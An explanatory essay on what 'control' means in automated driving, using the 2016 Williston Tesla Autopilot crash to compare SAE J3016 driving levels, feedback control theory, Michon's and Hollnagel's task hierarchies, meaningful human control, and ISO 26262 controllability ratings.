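# The meanings of control in automated driving

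## The driving task and why the word control is disputed

Automated driving means handing some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle to hardware and software. In most cars that offer it, a person still sits behind the wheel. The system may steer and hold the speed while the person watches the road, or it may do all the driving until it signals the person to take over. Sharing the work this way makes it hard to say who is in control. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers use the word control to mean different things, so the question can have several correct answers for the same drive. The disagreement matters because people rely on some notion of control when they design vehicles, instruct drivers and decide whom to hold responsible after a crash.

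### The crash near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph, passed underneath and lost its roof, then ran through a culvert and two wire fences and hit a utility pole. The driver, a 40-year-old man travelling alone, died. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the drive largely from data stored in the car. It published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

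Autopilot was Tesla's name for a group of functions, two of which mattered here. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed for a vehicle ahead, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. Both were working, but neither could reliably recognise a vehicle crossing from the side. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking had the same limitation; Tesla had designed them for slower or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane. The log contains no sign that the car detected the truck, and the car gave no warning and did not slow down.

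The driver did very little during the 41-minute trip. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The instrument panel displayed a warning to hold the steering wheel seven times, and a chime followed six of those warnings. The louder second chime never sounded, so he must have touched the wheel soon enough to reset the sequence. He last acted, according to the recorded data, 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph, nine above the limit. He did not brake or steer after that. From the crest of the road, the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The investigators found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or drugs in the car's driver, and they could not establish why he was not paying attention.

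Tesla's manual required much more of him. It described Autosteer as a hands-on feature, told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and restricted the system to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". US-27A has junctions and private driveways, so it is not a limited-access road. Christopher Hart, a board member, wrote in a concurring statement that it is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read the manual. The software enforced almost none of these requirements. It would have let the car travel at 90 mph on that road, and it allowed minutes of hands-free driving.

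There is a good case that the man in the driver's seat was in control of the car. He had switched Autopilot on and chosen the speed, and he could have overruled the system at any moment. The steering wheel and brakes worked, and he had several seconds to use them. The manual had told him that watching the road was his job. On this understanding, control is a power that comes with a duty, and he still had that power even though he didn't use it.

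There is about as good a case that the driver was not in control. For the last 111 seconds nothing he did altered the car's path or speed, and the investigators found no indication that he knew the truck was there. If being in control means that what a person sees on the road shapes what the vehicle does, he was not in control. It is also hard to argue that Autopilot was. It governed speed and lane position very well, but nothing in the car responded to the truck, which was the only thing that mattered by then.

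Better records would not show which of these answers is right, because two people can accept every line of Tesla's log and still disagree about whether the driver was in control. The NTSB did complain that the fifteen measurements listed in the US rule on crash recorders cannot settle "even the simplest questions of who/what controlled an automated vehicle". But Tesla's log held 53 variables, and it shows well enough which functions were running and when the driver intervened.

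### The driving task and the six levels

Engineers can describe the same drive without the word "control" by using the terms in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard most people in the field call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued J3016 in January 2014. That edition was twelve pages long and gave detailed definitions for only the three highest levels of automation; the 2021 edition is 41 pages long. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe how the standard began as a shared vocabulary for technical work and later expanded to cover the roles of people, and eventually fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

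Its basic unit is the *dynamic driving task*: everything a driver must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE divides the task into six subtasks:

- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- monitoring the surroundings, which includes detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
- carrying out that response;
- planning manoeuvres;
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

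The driving task does not include deciding whether, when or where to travel. A *driving automation system* is hardware and software that performs part or all of the task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not count, because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Ordinary cruise control does not count either, because it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car.

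The scheme also includes the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain types of road, a range of speeds, daylight or dry weather. The *fallback* is what must happen when the system can no longer do its part, because something has failed or the car is leaving the domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or someone or something brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, for example by parking it on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

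The levels follow from asking who does which of these things.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Nothing sustained; it may warn, or intervene for a moment | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or manages speed, one of the two | Do the rest, supervise the system, step in at once when necessary |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and manages speed | Watch the road, supervise the system, step in at once when necessary |
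| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task within its design domain | Stay ready to take over when the system asks, or when the vehicle has an evident fault |
| 4, high automation | Performs the whole task and the fallback within its design domain | Nothing; the person is a passenger |
| 5, full automation | The same, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing; the person is a passenger |

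The steps from Level 2 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 4 matter most to the person. At Level 2 the driver has to notice trouble without help, since the system recognises only some of what happens on the road. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising, and the system (which SAE calls an *automated driving system* at Levels 3 to 5) has to detect trouble, prompt the person to take over, and keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. At Level 4 the system has to handle the trouble even if the person is asleep.

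Autopilot in the Williston car was a Level 2 system. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 systems to refuse to run outside their design domain, but it leaves the driver of a Level 2 system to judge when engaging it is appropriate. Tesla had described Autopilot's domain in the manual and relied on the owner to stay within it. The NTSB argued that manufacturers have more reason to build limits into Level 2 systems than into higher-level ones, because Level 2 systems have more limitations, and recommended that they do so.

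The manufacturer assigns a level based on what the system is designed to do, not on a measurement of how capable the car is. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. The level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. It also describes the role each party is *expected* to play, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE's example, a person who has dozed off in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still the "fallback-ready user", even though they are not ready to take over. By the same reasoning, the man in the Tesla was the driver until the moment of impact.

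In late 2026, the automation in privately owned cars is overwhelmingly Level 1 and Level 2. Level 3 is available in a few expensive models, under narrow conditions. Level 4 robotaxis such as Waymo's carry paying passengers inside mapped areas of particular cities, and Level 5 does not exist. An unsigned consumer guide of February 2026, *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)*, likewise reports that Level 3 is stalling and robotaxis are spreading, but it is weak evidence for anything more exact.

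### SAE's advice against the word

Section 7.3 of J3016 covers "control" in a chapter on terms that engineers should stop using, which also includes "autonomous" and "self-driving". J3016 strongly discourages statements such as "the driver has control" because the word has "numerous technical, legal, and popular meanings". It gives two examples. In law, "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can each mean something different, and all of them may have little to do with an engineer's control loop. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may also wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the vehicle.

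Instead of control, J3016 recommends saying who *performs the dynamic driving task*, or which part of it they perform. It also recommends *operate*, which it defines as performing the whole task. It keeps the word control in two technical terms, lateral and longitudinal vehicle motion control, which mean steering and managing speed. For any wider use, it recommends first specifying the control system. This means stating the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs to the extent that a human designer has determined them, and the authority of the people or computers involved to the extent that no designer has. The standard quotes this approach from a 2015 essay by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith.

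The advice still stands, as far as the catalogues show. In March 2026, SAE International's catalogue listed the April 2021 edition and no successor. By May 2026, the document's international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), had the status "to be revised", so a new edition may be coming.

The replacement vocabulary helps considerably in describing the Williston crash. Autopilot performed the steering and speed subtasks, while detecting and responding to the truck was the driver's task, which nobody performed. This description is clearer than saying either that the driver was in control or that he was not, and it keeps what was true in both statements.

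But the ambiguity remains. SAE International concedes in a note that "drive", "operate" and "driver" may also have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones, which is the same complaint it makes about "control". The standard also uses "driver" in two ways. Its definition covers someone who performs at least part of the task or the fallback in real time, while its opening pages say that a driver who neglects the task is still the driver. Only the second use fits the man at Williston in his last two minutes. SAE also says that its assignment of roles concerns the technical side of operating a vehicle, not the legal side. J3016 is not meant to settle whether it was reasonable to give this man that role, whether he was capable of filling it, or whether he should answer for failing in it, though these questions are most of what people want to know when they ask who was in control.

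### Three questions in one

The human-machine control problem is easier to handle as three questions. The conceptual question is what counts as control over a vehicle when a machine does some or all of the driving. The technical question is how engineers can build a vehicle so that someone keeps control in the chosen sense. The behavioural question is whether people can exercise that control for hours at a stretch and on an ordinary commute.

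Two US agencies examined the Williston car, and their findings appear to conflict because they addressed different questions among these. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets vehicle safety standards, opened a defect investigation covering about 43,000 Teslas. It closed the investigation in January 2017 with NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), having identified no defect and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. Eight months later, the NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, due to overreliance on the automation. It added that the car's design had contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for so long. NHTSA had compared the car with its specification, while the NTSB was asking whether the specification gave the driver a job he was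 likely to do.

What engineers need to fix depends on what control means. Autopilot needed no repair if control is the power to override the machine, because it preserved that power completely. But if control requires a person to be following the road, the car was measuring the wrong thing. It inferred attention from the turning force on the steering wheel, which the mere weight of a hand could supply. The NTSB took the second view, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. Tesla's September 2016 software update shortened the hands-off intervals at highway speed and locked Autosteer for up to an hour after three ignored warnings. The system still relied on the wheel to infer attention, and drivers could still engage it on any road with adequate lane markings. General Motors instead used a small camera in the Cadillac CT6 to follow the position of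 the driver's head. On 1 March 2019, another Tesla, a Model 3, struck a semitrailer crossing a highway at Delray Beach, Florida, as recorded in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

Whether any sensor can do the job depends on how well people can supervise automation. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance, and that many drivers do not fully understand what their systems can and cannot do. If so, the Level 2 role in the table above may be clearly defined but more than most people can sustain. A camera would then detect lapses sooner without making them less likely, and designers would have to change the role or look beyond the driver for control.

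A group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands took up the three questions together in a project called Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems, which ran from 2017 to 2021. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) brings together the project's results. The philosophers set out to define the kind of control that matters and to relate it to moral and legal responsibility. The behavioural scientists studied how automation affects people's abilities and motivation, and which abilities people would need to keep such a system under control. The traffic engineers studied how to achieve this control in moving traffic, among human and artificial drivers, while making the road system more efficient.

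The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it usually meant control by a designated operator such as a military commander. The Delft group ties it less closely to a designated operator. The group starts from the premise that people and institutions, not hardware or software, should ultimately be in control of driving in mixed traffic and morally responsible for it, even when nobody is directly controlling the vehicle. This premise is a moral commitment that no experiment could establish. The group defends it by pointing to what it calls responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it is difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible because a machine acted. It proposes two conditions, tracking and tracing, for judging whether the right kind of control is present.

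It uses "control" to mean influence over a system that includes the drivers, policymakers, traffic rules and technology. This is a much wider meaning than the one in J3016. By this definition, the people who decided how many minutes a driver could go without touching the wheel also had some control over the car in the Williston crash, and they had exercised it long before the driver left home.

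## Control as feedback and as levels of the driving task

The Delft group uses "control" about as broadly as the word allows. Control engineers use it much more narrowly, to mean keeping a quantity near a chosen value while other things push it away. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and Autosteer did it for the Williston car's position in its lane.

Feedback control, which engineers also call closed-loop control, has five parts. The *goal value* is what the controlled quantity should be, such as a position in the middle of the lane, and the *measurement* is what it is now. The *error* is the difference between the two. The *correcting action* is what the controller does to reduce the error, and a *disturbance* is anything else that changes the quantity, such as a gust of wind or a sloping road. The correcting action changes the next measurement, so the parts form a loop.

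### A steering law

On a straight road, a simple law for keeping a car in its lane is

$$\delta = -k_1\,y - k_2\,\psi$$

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels, y is the car's distance from the lane centre, and ψ is its heading error, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the road. All three are positive to the left. The *gains* k₁ and k₂ set how much steering the controller applies per metre of distance and per degree of heading error. The minus signs make the car steer right when it is too far left. The goal values for y and ψ are both zero, so the measurements are also the errors.

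A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the middle of its lane, with a heading error of 1 degree, moves sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or about 0.5 m/s. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lane 3.6 m, the car has 0.9 m on each side and reaches the edge of the lane in about 1.7 seconds if nobody steers. Traffic researchers call this interval the *time-to-line-crossing*. *Supervisory Behaviour In Automobile Driving* defines it as the spare time before the car reaches either edge of the lane, assuming a fixed steering strategy.

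Now suppose the law is working, with k₁ set to 0.18 degrees of steering per metre and k₂ to 0.19 degrees per degree. At small angles the heading changes at the rate vδ/L, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles, say 2.8 m. The controller first turns the wheels 0.19 degrees against the heading error. The car drifts about 0.2 m off centre in the first second, then returns to within 2 cm of the centre after five seconds. Without the k₂ term, it would swing half a metre to either side indefinitely, because it would still be pointing across the lane each time it reached the centre.

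A weakness of the law is that it steers only when there is an error. If cancelling a steady crosswind takes 0.05 degrees of steering, the car has to sit almost 0.3 m off centre before the first term supplies that much. Engineers usually correct this with a third term, which adds up the error over time.

Psychologists borrowed the feedback loop to describe people. *Driver support systems and traffic safety* (Kuiken and Heijer, 1995) reviews models in which the driver is basically an error-correcting mechanism who attends to the task continuously and performs as well as the feedback allows. Most of the feedback is visual, though sound and the feel of the controls matter too. But Kuiken and Heijer report that even steering is too complex to be purely closed-loop. Drivers don't always need to correct an error immediately, and sometimes something else demands their attention. At such times they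 work in *open loop*, acting on a prediction of what the car and the road will do without continuously checking the result.

Time-to-line-crossing limits how long they can do this. *Supervisory Behaviour In Automobile Driving* compares it with a second way of predicting the driver's spare time, in which the driver's estimate of the car's position becomes less certain while the road is out of sight. The paper tests both on people who drove at various speeds with their vision temporarily blocked.

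Automation changes this limit. At 30 m/s, a heading error of even a tenth of a degree would use up the 0.9 m margin in 17 seconds. The driver at Williston did nothing for the last 111 seconds before the crash, which nobody could do in an ordinary car. When Autosteer took over the steering loop, it also removed a deadline that would have forced him to look up. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that the design let him disengage for so long.

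### Controllability in control theory

Control theory has its own precise use of the word *controllability*. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can bring it to any desired state in a finite time. For the car above, the state is the pair (y, ψ) and the input is the steering angle δ. Two equations describe how the state changes:

$$\dot{y} = v\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{L}\,\delta$$

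The dot means rate of change. Steering changes the heading, and the heading then changes the position, so a single input can reach both. The standard test collects these effects in a matrix:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & v^2/L \\ v/L & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the direct effect of steering on the state, and the second is its indirect effect, through the system's own dynamics. The system is controllable if neither column is a multiple of the other, that is, when the determinant, −v³/L², is not zero. It is therefore controllable only when the car is moving, because turning the wheels of a stationary car doesn't move it sideways.

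The result concerns only the machine, not who or what supplies the inputs or whether a person could work them out in 1.7 seconds. A moving car is equally controllable in this sense whether the driver's seat is empty or occupied by an expert driver. This simple version also ignores the limits of tyre grip. In vehicle safety standards, "controllability" instead means the likelihood that the people involved can avert harm.

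Even for a machine, successful control takes more than controllability. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who apply control theory to safety management, argue that successful control has four necessary conditions. The controller needs a model of the system. The system must be controllable, and it must also be *observable*, which means that its state can be worked out from the measurements. There must also be a preference function, which ranks outcomes from better to worse.

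The Williston crash was closer to a failure of observability than of controllability, because the truck could not have increased the error in either of Autopilot's two feedback loops.

### Michon's three levels

A feedback loop has to get its goal value from outside. The steering law doesn't determine which lane or road the car should be on. The loop's gains also come from outside, and they may need to change. Michon and Kuiken, in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, describe an early remedy called the precognitive loop, a switch that resets the parameters of a driver model when conditions change, for example when a dry road becomes icy.

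John Michon, a psychologist at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, gave the best-known account of where the goals come from. In 1985 he divided the driving task into three levels:

- *Strategic* tasks concern the trip as a whole, such as the destination and the route.
- *Tactical* tasks are manoeuvres, such as overtaking, turning or giving way. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006) describes them as governing safe interactions with the surroundings and other vehicles.
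- *Operational* tasks are the small movements of wheel and pedals that keep the car stable. They correspond roughly to what J3016 calls vehicle motion control.

These levels classify the work of driving, whereas the SAE levels describe how a person and a system divide that work. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) applies levels derived from Michon's to drivers who use a touchscreen. Strategic decisions take minutes or more, tactical decisions take seconds, and operational corrections take fractions of a second. A driver with a message to answer might make a strategic decision to pull over first, or a tactical decision to answer now, on this stretch of road. Slowing down a little or leaving a larger gap to the car ahead while typing is an operational adjustment.

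Michon's scheme adds a hierarchy of goals to the single loop, with each level setting the goals for the one below. A decision to overtake changes the goal value for y by one lane width, 3.6 m in the example. The same steering law can then move the car across, but it provides no way to judge whether overtaking was a good idea.

*Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017) describes software used in an urban driving project at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Its three layers follow the levels described by Michon and by the engineer Donges, who called them navigation, guidance and stabilisation. The navigation layer uses a road network to calculate a route. The guidance layer plans behaviour from a description of the scene, including lanes and other road users. The stabilisation layer receives a few simple measurements directly,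 so that it can react quickly, as in emergency braking.

Ulbrich and colleagues also point out that higher levels don't necessarily need more thought, because the levels describe what task someone is solving, not how they solve it. A commuter may navigate by habit, and so have strategic control of the trip without thinking about it, while a learner in a first lesson has to think hard just to steer.

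The scheme is still in common use. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) sorts theories of driver multitasking by Michon's levels. *How to Drive* (2024) notes that SAE's dynamic driving task consists of the operational and tactical functions.

### Hollnagel's nested loops

Michon wrote that a complete model of the driver should enable control "to switch from one level to the other" at the right moments. In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau object that control would then be on only one level at a time. Real drivers hold their lane, overtake and monitor the fuel gauge at the same time. The objection is valid for Michon's sentence but not for the three levels themselves, which can run simultaneously, as they do in the Braunschweig software.

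The model that Hollnagel and colleagues propose came out of a project at the carmaker Saab. It has four loops, all running together.

| Loop | What it governs | Kind of control | Attention it needs | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Destination and criteria for the drive | Open loop | High | Minutes, mostly before the journey |
| Monitoring | The car's condition and location; traffic, signs and hazards | Open and closed loop | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | 10 minutes to the whole trip |
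| Regulating | Target speed, manoeuvres, position relative to other traffic | Mostly closed loop, some anticipation | High for uncommon manoeuvres | 1 second to 1 minute |
| Tracking | Holding speed, distance and lane position | Closed loop | None | Under 1 second |

The steering law belongs in the bottom row. Each loop sets goals for the loops below it, and feedback usually travels back up, so the model can show how a problem in one loop affects the others. A driver who learns that an appointment is earlier than expected has a new goal in the top loop, and may then make riskier manoeuvres in the lower ones. Effects also move upward. A safety system that intervenes during tracking disturbs regulating, and a large enough disturbance reaches monitoring. Hollnagel and colleagues rated only tracking as highly automated. A Level 4 robotaxi now performs the three lower loops and leaves part of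 targeting to the passenger.

The model's larger departure from Michon is to describe the driver and the car as one unit, the *joint driver-vehicle system*. This unit is in control of a situation if no unexpected conditions arise, or if it can avoid the unwanted outcomes of any that do. Effective control also requires the unit to be in control in all four loops at once.

The levels describe Williston more clearly than the single loop could. Tracking worked until the impact, and regulating had a target speed, which the driver had chosen. But neither the driver nor the car was doing the part of monitoring that deals with traffic and hazards. The joint system was therefore out of control well before anything looked wrong from the outside.

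That verdict depends on the rule about all four loops, because the definition alone is less helpful. Read literally, its first half counts any inattentive driver on an empty road as in control until something unexpected happens. Hollnagel and colleagues explain that they mean the joint system can *prevent* unexpected conditions, which requires much more than luck. The second half depends on whether it is "possible to avoid" the bad outcome. For the driver at Williston, this could mean either what he had the power to do or what he would have done in his actual state of attention, so the definition does not settle the earlier dispute about whether he was in control.

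### Software and passengers as controllers

Two philosophers in the Delft group turned Michon's levels into a general test of control. On their reading, an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and the agent loses control once the vehicle responds to none of these. They admit it is unclear how far Michon's levels amount to a general notion of control, but they consider their reading reasonable.

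By this test, lane-keeping software is in control because the wheels turn as it commands. Even a passenger who gets into a robotaxi, names a street and falls asleep is in control, because the car responds to the passenger's plan. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), a paper on engineering terminology, likewise describes control of the strategic tasks as determined by the user, who can exercise it simply by defining the automation's objectives.

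The Delft philosophers complain that such a notion demands too little to secure either safety or responsibility. If a very general plan is enough for control, people may count as in control while a process they neither understand nor influence determines everything that matters, and the car may do things they would never have wanted. The test also treats human and artificial controllers alike, though only people can answer for a crash. If software is the controller at the moment of impact, correctly identifying the controller does not identify anyone who can be blamed. The philosophers propose instead to examine which human reasons a vehicle responds to, and to rank those reasons by how closely they bear on its behaviour.

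Much of the trouble comes from the word "or" in the test. If it were replaced with "and", neither the sleeping passenger nor the software, which did not choose the street, would be in control. The rule about all four loops is similar, but Hollnagel and colleagues apply it to the driver and car together. Requiring every level of a single agent is too strict, because nobody would be in control on an ordinary robotaxi trip, even when every part of the task was going well. It seems better to keep "or" and always name the level. The passenger then has strategic control, and the software has tactical and operational control. This is accurate, but it doesn't address the complaint about responsibility.

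The engineer can reply that the levels were never meant to settle who answers for a crash. In his 1985 essay, Michon criticized psychological models of the driver and wanted a better account of how people think while driving. He later used the levels in a European project, described by Michon and Kuiken, that aimed to build an electronic co-driver, with a navigation system for the strategic level, collision avoidance for the tactical level, and help with speed and heading for the operational level. The co-driver stored a range of acceptable values for each traffic situation. It stayed silent while the driver kept within that range and produced a message, such as a spoken phrase or a change in the feel of the accelerator pedal, when the driver strayed outside it. This is also a feedback loop, in which the driver makes most of the corrections. To build it, the designers needed to know which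 task a driver was performing and what help would suit that task, but they didn't need to decide who would be responsible for a crash.

The reply succeeds as a defence of Michon. It works less well for Hollnagel and colleagues, who do set out to define being in control. Their definition refers to "unwanted" outcomes but does not specify who must not want them, and a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb may judge the same manoeuvre differently. The reply also matters for liability. If the levels only describe tasks, a carmaker cannot show that a customer was responsible for a crash by pointing out that the customer chose the destination, or even that the customer could have turned the wheel.

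## Controllability as a safety rating

Safety engineers rate controllability under ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Controllability here means people's chances of averting harm, which is different from the control-theory property of the same name. A manufacturer that follows the standard lists the ways a system could malfunction, works out when each malfunction would be dangerous, and estimates how many people could avert the harm. The more people who could, the less the manufacturer has to do to prevent the malfunction.

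Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, traces this kind of rating to DRIVE, a group of European research projects of the early 1990s. The DRIVE researchers sorted faults into five categories, from a mere nuisance to uncontrollable. Ranking faults by their worst outcome is not much use, because almost any fault on the road could conceivably kill someone. A later project, CAST, simulated some of these hazards, and the results correlated with ratings made beforehand at a desk.

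### From a fault to an integrity level

ISO 26262 uses three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control. Together, the three ratings determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

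The standard presents this as a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the simpler rule of adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and the manufacturer's normal quality management is enough. Monkhouse points out that the ASIL first expresses how risky a hazardous event is and later determines how rigorously engineers must design the system. For hardware, ASIL D means aiming for less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation.

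Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when a fault in its emergency braking system applies the brakes fully, at 8 m/s², with nothing ahead. Another car is following one second behind, a gap of 33 m. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The driver would need a gap of 50 m to avoid a collision, so the second car hits the first at a speed difference of about 43 km/h. That can cause life-threatening injuries, so S3 is reasonable. Motorway driving with traffic behind is common, which suggests E4. Few following drivers could avoid the crash, which means C3. The sum is 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also lists some types of unwanted braking as examples of ASIL D.

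If a monitor releases the brakes after half a second, the first car loses only 4 m/s. If that car then holds its new speed, the following driver has about eight seconds before the cars touch. Such brief braking might be rated S1 and C1, giving a sum of 6 and no ASIL. But the monitor now prevents the serious crash, so it has to meet ASIL D. Analysts therefore rate a hazard as if the safeguards did not exist. Engineers often design to limits like this half-second cutoff. In Monkhouse's example for an engine controller, the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver has asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second.

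The rating also depends on how finely the analyst describes the situation. If gaps of one second or less make up only 5% of driving time, exposure falls to E3 and the braking hazard gets ASIL C. Adding rain or a bend to the description makes the situation rarer still. In a study that applies ISO 26262 to automated lane centring, NHTSA uses the worst rating a hazard receives in any of 48 driving scenarios. This is sensible, but it doesn't help if the analyst has defined every scenario so narrowly that they are all rare.

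### Twenty drivers out of twenty

The controllability classes correspond to percentages of people.

| Class | Description | Share who can avert the harm | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | An argument that the fault does not impair safe driving |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | Expert judgement |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90%, but less than 99% | A test with about 20 drivers, or expert judgement |
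| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | None needed, as this is the worst case |

The percentages refer to average drivers with ordinary training who are in a fit condition to drive, and to other people on the road.

The usual guide to testing is the RESPONSE 3 code of practice, which came out of a European research project on driver assistance. Testers recruit ordinary drivers who do not know what is about to happen, trigger the fault, and record whether each driver avoids the crash. Because testers cannot risk a real collision, they may use a soft target or check whether the driver reacted strongly enough while the crash was still avoidable. Under the code, 20 successes out of 20 count as evidence for C2, and an annex to ISO 26262 refers to the same test.

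If a share *p* of all drivers can cope with the fault, the probability that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 20 this is about 0.04. A perfect result would therefore be very unlikely if only 85% of drivers could cope, and the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true share is higher. To show some other share at the same confidence, they need at least

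$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

drivers, all of whom must succeed. This gives 29 drivers for 90% and 299 for 99%. A single failure raises the number for 90% from 29 to 46.

The accepted test for C2, which all 20 drivers must pass, shows only that at least 85% of drivers can control the fault, although the class begins at 90%. A fault that exactly 90% of drivers could handle has a 12% chance of passing, and one that 88% could handle, which belongs in C3, still has an 8% chance. The test also often rejects systems that qualify for C2. If 95% of drivers can cope, at least one of the 20 will fail in about 64% of tests. A C1 test requires 299 drivers, and even if 99.9% of all drivers could cope, at least one of the 299 would fail in about one test in four. Each result applies to only one version of the system in one scenario.

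Engineers therefore rely heavily on expert judgement, especially to separate C1 from C2. Monkhouse considers this workable in an industry that changed its products slowly and kept much the same steering wheel and pedals for a century. Automation removes that stability, and statistics cannot make up for its loss, because a test only shows what people can do in the state they are in when tested. A half-hour session with twenty alert volunteers is poor evidence of how commuters will perform after supervising a reliable system for a year.

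### The rating without an attentive driver

Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind the traditional approach. The first, which she traces to the Vienna Convention on road traffic, is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it. The second is that the driver is always part of the control loop and therefore aware of the surroundings. The third is that a system that detects its own failure can simply switch off, because the driver will carry on without it.

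The third assumption already causes problems for lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it drifts. As Monkhouse observes, a driver who needs this help has probably stopped paying attention, so switching the system off is the wrong response to a fault at that moment.

At Level 2, the rating depends on how attentive the analyst assumes the driver is. Suppose lane centring fails without warning in the earlier steering example, where the driver has about 1.7 seconds before the car reaches the edge of its lane. If a driver who is watching the road and holding the wheel can easily correct this, C1 is reasonable, and with S3 and E4 the hazard gets ASIL B. For a driver looking at a phone, the rating is C3, and the same fault gets ASIL D. NHTSA's study analyses Level 2 separately for engaged and unengaged drivers, and describes the second case as foreseeable misuse.

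Rating controllability only for engaged drivers would be convenient for the manufacturer, but it assumes that drivers stay engaged, which is in doubt. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, ask whether an average driver can reasonably sustain the vigilance that Tesla's Autopilot requires. The controllability rating cannot answer that question, because its average driver is attentive by definition. Experiments on inattentive drivers can, and if lapses are common, the rating should be based on distracted drivers.

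At Level 3, the user is allowed to stop watching the road, so inattention no longer counts as misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues report research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover, but that is too slow for a fault that puts the car out of its lane in 1.7 seconds. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that hazards will generally be rated C3 from Level 3 upwards. The system then has to keep the car safe by itself after a fault, which usually means duplicating parts. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that engineers must re-analyse older components that the automation relies on. Their designers assumed a driver would act as backup, and without one the components must meet stricter requirements.

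When nobody is at the wheel, most analysts rate every hazard C3, so the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. This is cautious, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of controllability, because other people on the road may still be able to avert a crash. In the braking example, the driver behind was best placed to do that, and can react to a robotaxi as well as to any other car.

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two measures to supplement the controllability rating in driverless vehicles. Several of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. *Predictability* is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's actions before they have to commit to a response. *Transferability* is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback,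 and to reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. It has four classes, from T0 for a seamless switch to T3 for no workable fallback. Shinde and colleagues would also compare the class claimed in the design with the class that tests support in a given setting. For example, the design might claim T1 for a truck that pulls onto the shoulder, but tests might support only T2 where the shoulder is blocked and the truck has to stop in its lane. The manufacturer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads.

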